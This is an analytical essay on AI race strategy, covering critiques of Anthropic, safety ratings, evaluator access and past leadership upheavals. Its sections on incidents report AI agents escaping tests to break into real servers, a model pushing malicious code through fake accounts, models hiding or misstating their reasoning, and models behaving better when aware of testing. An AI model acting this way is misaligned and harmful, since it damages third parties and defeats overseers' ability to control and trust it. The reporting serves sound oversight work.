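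Zarkesh describes how Anthropic's position changed. At first it was unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause under certain conditions even if other developers did not. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier and pressuring OpenAI and Google, and that it helped Chinese developers, who trained on its models' outputs.

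The letter also suggests that the belief in a rival's carelessness might come from a developer's need to justify its own speed. Anthropic's speed is harder for it to justify if it thinks well of its competitors, so it has an incentive to think badly of them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes each developer's opinion of its rival as given. But if Zarkesh is right, racing lowers that opinion, and the lower opinion then justifies more racing.

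This is one person's account, and it can't show how fast OpenAI or Google would have moved without Anthropic. Ordinary commercial pressure could explain the same policy changes. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with valuable safety research and "meaningful unilateral sacrifices", including delaying pretraining and moving many researchers to safety work. A company caught in the simplest form of the trap wouldn't have made those sacrifices.

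*Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter. But its chief executive, Amodei, has explained the company's reasoning in his essays. In September, he wrote that refusing to build AI would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has therefore tried to show that a careful company can succeed commercially.

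In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He describes a pull on competitors that he calls a "Race to the Top". To strengthen it, he asks new employees who joined because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

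In Polborn's model, a careful developer can't lower the risk by its own restraint, but it can by making the most reckless developer care less about winning or more about catastrophe. It could do that without a lead by setting an example that rivals copy, as Amodei partly accepts. This is a real answer to the charge that Anthropic must win. But Amodei also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, which puts a saviour premium on beating China instead of OpenAI.

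Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's strategy draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks even the best practices available are far from adequate, so improving them does not justify the race towards superintelligence. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, agrees that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices, but expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead left to use for safety when it matters.

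So8res (2026) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that a company which builds superintelligence because it would be safer than its rivals has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. Amodei has tried to do this by proposing common limits, though he did so late. In his defence, he says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

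### Weakening careful and reckless developers

Suppose one developer is careful and the other is reckless. In the case where only the winner's safety matters, we assume the careful one causes a catastrophe 5% of the time if it wins, and the reckless one 30%. In the case where the least restrained developer sets the risk, we assume the careful one has a π of 0.01 and the reckless one a π of 0.1, with α at 3. Polborn's developers start out even, but his reasoning also works if one has a head start that makes it more likely to win than the other when both take the same precautions.

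| What outsiders do | Risk if only the winner's safety counts | Lowest lasting risk if the least restrained developer sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut a careful leader's chance of winning from 70% to 40% | rises from 12.5% to 20% | rises from 5.8% to 6.4% |
| Cut a reckless leader's chance from 70% to 40% | falls from 22.5% to 15% | rises from 5.6% to 6.5% |
| Cut a reckless follower's chance from 30% to 10% | falls from 12.5% to 7.5% | falls from 5.8% to 3.4% |

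The two columns measure different things, so only the direction of each change is comparable. In both, weakening the careful leader does harm and weakening the reckless follower helps. Weakening the reckless leader helps if only the winner counts, because the careful developer wins more often. If the loser counts too, it does harm, because the reckless developer still determines the risk and a closer contest gives it more reason to loosen its limits.

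Forcing a developer out altogether has a different effect. When one reckless developer and two careful ones start level, the lowest lasting risk is 6.1%. It falls to 0.7% if the reckless developer is forced out and rises to 6.7% if a careful one is. The result is the same whether the reckless developer was in first place or last.

If developers copy whoever succeeds, the influence of the developer being weakened matters more than its rank. Damaging a prominent careful company could convince others that caution is a disadvantage, while damaging a prominent reckless one could make them more careful. A reckless developer that is behind and that nobody imitates matters less, unless it goes on to win the race.

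Weakening a leader that believes it is the safest developer doesn't change that belief. It may even make the saviour premium more pressing, since a leader three months ahead can wait a while without letting its rival go first, but a leader level with its rival can't. Good evidence that the rival is careful would be a better way to get the leader to wait. In the earlier example, a leader that raised its estimate of the rival's safety from 75% to 80% would, without being weakened, hold back until AGI was worth 12.5 instead of 6.25.

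## How well can outsiders judge the caution of the leader and the runner-up?

Good evidence of a developer's caution is hard to get, for its rivals as well as for the public. People who look for it often mix up the developer's stated policy, its conduct under pressure, and the behaviour of its models.

A stated policy is a promise by the developer, such as to stop training if a model passes some test of dangerous ability. Conduct under pressure is what the developer does when keeping that promise would mean losing money or time. Model behaviour is what the developer's AI does when somebody tests it, such as refusing a harmful request or cheating to finish a task.

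Outsiders can judge a company's caution directly only by its conduct. Published policies are less reliable evidence, because a company can rewrite a strict policy when it becomes inconvenient. A model's behavior is also less reliable, because a careful company can build a model that behaves badly, which nobody knows how to reliably prevent, and a careless company can sell a well-behaved model that is too weak to do much damage.

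### What the safety ratings measure

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, reviewed 37 indicators for nine companies. They graded each company in six domains, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and the institute averaged the results. The table gives the overall scores and the scores for four of the domains.

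| Developer | Score | Grade | Winter 2025 grade | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F | F | D− | D |
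| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D− | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not rated | F | F | F | D− |

Anthropic is 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI, or about one step on the letter scale. But they have the same letter grades in the two domains most relevant to catastrophe, risk assessment and existential safety, and OpenAI scores slightly higher on risk assessment. Anthropic's lead comes mostly from governance (legal structure and whistleblower protection), current harms (B− to OpenAI's C) and openness. So the index is better evidence that Anthropic is well organised and open than that it has a better plan for dangerous AI. Reviewers called the industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate".

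The Chinese companies' low grades result from both a lack of caution and a lack of information. None of the three has published a safety framework, and only Z.ai answered the institute's survey. The reviewers thought these companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation, from which outsiders can learn little about what the companies would do by choice. xAI didn't answer the survey either, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

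The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public documents, can't verify what companies report about themselves, and may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to measure. It also can't judge how well companies protect their model weights from theft, which was one of Anthropic's two reasons for delaying its next model. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the security incidents, dismissals and pauses from which outsiders have since learned the most about Anthropic and OpenAI.

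Other scorecards add limited evidence. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims were last current in September 2025. The institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence and on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, so any agreement between these scorecards and the index would partly reflect shared material.

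### How much of a gap in ratings is real?

A developer with a very high score probably deserves a high score, but it has probably also been lucky. Perhaps the reviewers happened to weigh its strengths heavily, or it published a good document just before the deadline. The best estimate of its true quality is therefore closer to the average than its score is. The standard correction is

estimate = average + reliability × (score − average).

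Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between developers. It ranges from 0, when all the variation is error, to 1, when none of it is.

Suppose one developer scores 80 for caution and another scores 50, the average score is 60, and the scores have a reliability of 0.4. The best estimates of their true scores are then 68 (60 + 0.4 × 20) and 56 (60 − 0.4 × 10), so the 30-point gap shrinks to 12.

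| Reliability | Estimate for the 80 | Estimate for the 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 74 | 53 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 68 | 56 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 58 | 6 |
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The scores may also put the developers in the wrong order. If true quality and the errors both follow bell curves, true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the scores have a reliability of 0.4, the developer with the lower score has about a 14% chance of being the better one. Someone who took the scores at face value would put that chance at about 4%.

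The institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't use the reviewers' disagreements to estimate how reliable its index is. Suppose the random error in each company's score has a standard deviation of 0.25 points, which is less than one letter step. Reliability would then be about 0.91 across all nine companies, whose scores are widely spread, but only about 0.41 among the top three, whose scores are close together. Adjusting for this error moves the top three's scores towards their average of 2.32, so Anthropic's falls from 2.66 to 2.46 and OpenAI's rises from 2.28 to 2.30. The gap between them shrinks from 0.38 to 0.16, or about half a letter step. With that much error, outsiders could easily use the index to distinguish Anthropic from DeepSeek, but it would be little help in comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, which is the comparison that matters most to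 anyone thinking of weakening the leader.

This correction deals only with random error. If the index favours companies that publish a lot, it will do so every time, and averaging more reviewers' scores won't help. A steady ranking from one edition to the next also proves little, since most of the indicators and reviewers stay the same.

### Cheap promises and costly ones

A signal of caution helps outsiders tell a careful developer from a careless one if the careless developer would lose too much by faking it, but not if both could send it equally easily.

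Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 90% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones would publicly call for a slowdown, hearing the developer make such a call raises the chance that it is careful from 50% to only 53%. If 60% of careful developers and 15% of careless ones would delay a major training run before anything had gone wrong, seeing the developer do so raises the chance from 50% to 80%.

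By this test, most of what developers say about pausing is weak evidence of caution, because a developer that never meant to pause could safely say the same. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that each offer applied only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

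Published safety frameworks look more binding, but the companies that publish them can change them. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approached danger thresholds, and some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

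Because all four developers retreated, we can't infer much from the retreat about which of them is the most cautious. A developer might drop a pledge out of honesty because it no longer expects to keep it, or it might keep a strict framework and ignore it. A framework is also no stricter than the person who can overrule it, so the reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group.

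Anthropic sent a costly signal when it gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its models. But its concerns were autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and a company can care a good deal about how governments use its AI without being willing to fall behind OpenAI. Its decision to delay training its next model bears much more directly on whether it would accept falling behind.

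### Who can look inside?

Outsiders rarely see a company's most important decisions, so they depend on evaluators who can. *Embedded* evaluators work inside a company with roughly the access that employees have. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, argues for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, and that a model may notice it is being tested. OpenAI has since chosen Apollo as an assessor, which gives Apollo an interest in this argument, but the argument is still good.

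Anthropic has gone furthest so far in letting outsiders judge its caution. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, but the company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

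Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client's employees would probably have to decline to audit that client.

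For judging caution, evaluators' lack of authority matters less than their social ties. Evaluators can report what a company does without having the power to stop it. But an evaluator who is honest about test results might still give friends the benefit of the doubt about their motives, and motives are a large part of what outsiders want to know.

OpenAI has been slower to give evaluators access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

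He also welcomes OpenAI's later release of figures on its models' *perplexity* over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure shows progress in training. Publishing it is a credible signal to the extent that OpenAI gives up some competitive advantage by helping rivals judge how fast it is moving. Anthropic lists training information as commercially sensitive. Publishing perplexity would also make it harder for OpenAI to speed up in secret while calling for a slowdown. But the figures can't show how much progress OpenAI would be willing to give up.

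Incident reports are easy to misread. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The company found three in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only after gathering more transcripts to share with METR in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incident as serious.

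A company that searches this thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't look. If one developer has four incidents and finds them all, while another has ten and finds two, the safer one reports twice as many. Outside access can also help uncover incidents. Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing to be examined, about seven months after it happened.

### A model that attacked strangers

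In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models can hack by asking them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The internet connection was on, as was then normal for AISI, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it, though the attack did no real harm (AISI, 2026).

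Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI's total for all models as ten of 122 runs. The other models together therefore account for one such run out of 79, or about 1%, and that run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

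AISI then replayed the test in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models, though Mythos 5's were the worst.

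So the company with the best safety grade had made the most aggressive model in the test. The two results are compatible because the grade mostly describes policies and practices, while the test measured a model. But the test does show that Anthropic's methods failed to make Mythos 5 reliably respect the limits of a task. It also raises a question about the company's conduct, since Anthropic had already put Fable 5, the version with safeguards, on general sale. Either the company hadn't found this behaviour or it thought the safeguards were enough.

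But the test can't show whether Anthropic, or OpenAI in its place, would have delayed the model had it known. Anthropic's response is somewhat better evidence of caution. It published its own investigation, including the number of bad runs, on the same day as AISI's. But even a less cautious company would have had reason to do that if it knew AISI was about to publish.

Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. One explanation is better training, which would be to Anthropic's credit. The other is that newer models are more aware of being tested. If so, good results from any developer will become weaker evidence as models improve. Bad results will still count, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model's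 reasoning mentions that it might be in a simulation.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI accuses the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust". It said they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it hasn't published the details.

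Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says she was told the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say that she had been given access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

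Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence is inside OpenAI. Even if they could, they might still not know how cautious the company is. A careful developer would punish people who mishandled secrets, since stolen secrets can help a reckless rival, but a careless one might use the same rule to remove people who slowed it down.

OpenAI's next actions are more informative. Korbak and colleagues feared that it would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, so the worst of what they feared hasn't happened, but the agreement gave narrower access than Altman had promised.

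The dismissals may also make OpenAI harder to judge in future. The three write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, outsiders will hear less from inside the company, whether or not the dismissals were justified, and silence from its staff will be weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

Changes to OpenAI's safety teams are similarly hard to interpret. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, reports that in August the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. That could mean more people now take responsibility for safety, or that nobody does. An evaluator could find out by checking who has the power to delay a model and whether they have used it since August.

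### Staff who fear their own models

In late November, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates contributed to the report. They described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some that hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some of these people thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

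This is strong evidence that people close to the technology think it is dangerous, but weaker evidence about caution. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that the executives would put profit first. That fear is a prediction about conduct from people who know the executives better than any outsider does. But Mills' sources chose to talk, and contented employees have less reason to contact a reporter.

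The report doesn't help much in comparing the leader's caution with the runner-up's either, because it describes the same fears at both. Even if more of Anthropic's staff were afraid, that could be because its models were more dangerous or because it hires more people who already worry about AI.

Holding a model back also doesn't prove that a company is careful. It may lack the computing power to serve the model to customers, or want to keep a strong research tool to itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even if that hurt it. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Both replies are easy to give until one of the companies has to choose between a dangerous model and falling behind.

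### Why the runner-up is harder to judge

Journalists, regulators and evaluators pay most attention to whichever company has the most powerful models. The leader also reaches each dangerous ability first, so it has to decide what to do while they are watching closely. When the runner-up later faces the same decision, its choice often looks ordinary because the leader has already made one.

The runner-up can have a cleaner record without being more cautious. Suppose both developers promise to stop at a certain level of capability. The leader reaches it and carries on, while the runner-up is still three months away. The leader has now broken its promise, but the runner-up has not yet had to keep its own. Outsiders who compare the two records might weaken the leader in favour of a company that would have done the same.

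Outsiders know an unusual amount about OpenAI for a runner-up. METR has investigated its most serious incident, and the company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey and has led before, with GPT-4. Its conduct then is poor evidence of how it would act in the lead now, because today's models are far more dangerous and the company has changed a good deal. Google could also take the lead, and outsiders know less about what it would do. The Future of Life Institute couldn't determine which body inside Google can stop a model's release independently of the company's executives.

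The less outsiders know about a developer, the further they should adjust its rating toward the average. Suppose the leader scores 66 for caution with a reliability of 0.6, and the runner-up scores 70 with a reliability of 0.2. If the average is 60, the best estimates are 63.6 for the leader and 62 for the runner-up, so the leader is probably more cautious despite its lower score. The same correction raises the estimate for a little-known developer with a below-average score, because outsiders who know little about a developer have reason to expect it to be near the average.

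Even if outsiders knew exactly how the runner-up behaves now, they might not be able to predict how it would behave in the lead. A developer that is behind may cut corners to catch up and take more care once it is ahead, as Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests. Or it may look careful only because it doesn't yet have a dangerous system that it is tempted to use. Taking the lead can also change its policy, if its promise to pause depends on what its competitors are doing. And a company that takes the lead will probably gain customers and investors who expect it to stay there.

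Outsiders could reduce some of this uncertainty before anyone has to act on it. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could ask each of them the same questions: who can stop a training run, how often they have done so, and what the company did with its chips while the run was stopped. For the answers to be comparable, OpenAI would have to give METR the access that Altman promised, and both companies would have to let METR publish its findings.

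## What happened when AI leaders were overtaken or attacked?

Outsiders can't know in advance how a developer would behave after gaining or losing the lead, but they can look at what happened to earlier leaders. Since 2015, leading AI developers have faced a new rival founded to oppose them, a competitor's hit product, a board revolt and a government blacklisting.

### A counterweight to Google

Google was the clear leader in 2015. It had bought the London company DeepMind the year before, and it employed many of the best-known researchers in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. On 25 May that year, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good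 for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI made the email public.

Musk was mainly afraid that DeepMind would end up with too much power. In early 2016 he wrote that the company was causing him extreme mental stress, because it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. OpenAI's founders also meant to be careful. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

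DeepMind seems to have responded at once. On 11 December, the day OpenAI announced its plans, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had recruited. He proposed raising the recruits' pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI still hired Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading researchers, which helped OpenAI and probably slowed Google a little. But the founders aimed to build a competitor, and adding a competitor does not by itself give the world more time.

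Google kept up its pace. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

Google and OpenAI collaborated on safety research even while bidding for the same people. Researchers from both companies wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, with colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley. A year later, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind jointly published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. The method was meant to make AI safer, and it also helped make ChatGPT good enough to sell.

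OpenAI then changed because it needed money. Musk wrote in December 2018 that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should forget about competing with Google. In 2019, OpenAI created a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues, and they started Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has said that they had their own idea of how to build AI safely, and that pursuing it was more productive than arguing with somebody else's. The founders included Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who had helped discover how predictably language models improve with more data and computing power. Within about a year and a half, Anthropic had its own chatbot.

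Losing those people may have delayed OpenAI, but it stayed ahead, and its next major model, GPT-4, held the longest public lead in Epoch AI's data.

The best argument for this second split is that Anthropic set an example. In September 2023, it published a policy that tied its safety measures to its models' dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar policy in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also asked the leading companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit.

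Nobody can know how fast Google would have moved without OpenAI. Google's later reluctance to release chatbots suggests that the public race would have started later, though another start-up might have begun it. The emails are also an incomplete record, because the two sides in a lawsuit chose most of what became public. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes more emails, photos and corporate documents from the trial, which lawyers also selected.

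### Google held back, then hurried

In January 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot it wouldn't release, and in May 2021 it described a successor, LaMDA. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two of the project's engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for a public release and that executives refused, saying the system didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought them back. So restraint can weaken a leader even when outsiders do nothing, because employees who want to release their work can go elsewhere.

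Google had motives besides caution. A chatbot that answers questions directly could hurt its business of selling advertisements beside search results. Google also had a reputation to protect. In November 2022, Meta had withdrawn its demonstration of Galactica, an AI model for scientists, after three days because of a public backlash.

Google was also restrained only about releasing AI. It kept building larger models, and in April 2022 it announced PaLM, which had about three times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3. This kind of restraint offers little protection against losing control of AI inside the company that makes it.

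OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first, so they had staff prepare one from an older model in about two weeks. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

At first Google's managers defended their restraint, telling staff that a mistake would hurt Google more than it would hurt a small company. But The New York Times reported that management had also declared a "code red", and that a presentation in January proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept and to speed up its reviews. Google had kept its language model LaMDA from the general public for 18 months before ChatGPT launched. It announced a chatbot, Bard, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch and opened it to people in the United States and Britain 111 days after the launch.

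Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that a manager responsible for Google's AI principles had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard wasn't ready. The manager said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the decision to more senior people. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, to move faster.

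Google's restraint about chatbots didn't last once it fell behind, but losing the lead may not have been the cause. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and kept it for safety research, partly because it didn't want to speed up the race. It released Claude in March 2023, a week before Bard opened to the public. Anthropic had no lead to lose, yet it gave up its restraint at almost the same time as Google. Both companies had just learned that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would forgive its mistakes. That discovery might have changed Google's mind even if Google had made the discovery before any competitor did.

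Falling behind also changed Google in ways that someone worried about AI safety might welcome. The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff in February 2023 that the company would hold back papers until it had turned the work into products. This probably slowed the companies behind Google a little, though it also hid more of Google's work. Google introduced its policy on dangerous capabilities in 2024, when it was behind, and had no such policy while it led.

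It's hard to generalize from this to the restraint that matters most. A company willing to risk embarrassment over a chatbot that makes things up might still refuse to build a system that nobody can control and that might kill the people who own it. Google has never had to choose, at least in public, between falling behind and building something it believed could cause a catastrophe.

### Could OpenAI lose its chief executive and keep its staff?

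A year after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI was the leading AI developer, and a nonprofit board had full legal power over it. On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members removed Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples.

The reasons came out slowly. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey reports that Altman once told the board a safety panel had approved three new features of GPT-4 when it had approved only one. Toner also said that Altman had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying Claude's release and compared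 OpenAI unfavourably with it.

Sutskever, who also voted to remove Altman, testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. In it, he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development.

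Toner has said the aim of firing Altman was to make OpenAI stronger and better able to pursue its mission, so it wasn't an attempt to slow the company down. Still, it's the closest anyone has come to testing whether a leading developer can lose its chief executive without its people and knowledge moving to another developer.

Microsoft was the obvious place for OpenAI's staff to go, because it had invested billions in the company, supplied its computing power and held a licence to much of its technology. By 20 November it had offered to hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the board resigned, and said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. The employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because a planned sale of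 their shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

If they had gone, most of the people who built GPT-4 would have been working together again on familiar chips. If the move had delayed them by three months, a rival less than three months behind would have taken the lead. Without such a rival, the world would have gained three months. After that, the same team would have been in front again, in a company that no nonprofit board could overrule.

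Another developer was in a position to gain from OpenAI's crisis however it ended. Reuters reported that the board asked Amodei to replace Altman and merge OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he declined. The Information reported that more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic over the weekend.

Altman was back in less than five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

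The result probably depended on how the board acted. The board gave the staff no evidence, so they had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors most of them didn't. Signing the letter also carried little risk, and we don't know how many would really have left. If the board had shown employees the memo on the first day, it might have kept more of their support, or might have lost it anyway once their shares were in danger.

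OpenAI first made its safety practice more formal. In December 2023 it published its framework for dangerous capabilities, which let the board reverse executives' decisions to release a model. Then the people who cared most about safety began to leave. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, which was less than a year old. Leike joined Anthropic, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed him there in August. Sutskever started a company, and so did Mira Murati, who had served as interim chief executive for two days.

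OpenAI's knowledge spread to other developers as people left, though this took a year or more. Some of those departures may have been unrelated to the crisis. But a failed attack on a leading developer can easily spread its knowledge this way, because the people on the losing side are the most likely to leave. If they were also the most careful, the developer becomes less cautious.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

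Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). That made it the leader in this market, though it is less clear whether it had the best models overall in February 2026. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei says the department threatened to drop the company, to label it a supply-chain risk, and to force it to remove the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since the label implies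 that Claude is a danger and using the Act implies that it is essential.

On 27 February, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon then made two formal designations under different laws, so two courts have been ruling on much the same dispute. According to a brief by Anthropic (2026), the federal court in California is considering the designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, and the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, is considering the one under section 4713 of title 41.

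| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | blocks the first designation for the time being |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | refuses to pause the second |
| 27 August | California | strikes down the first |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | upholds the second, by two votes to one |

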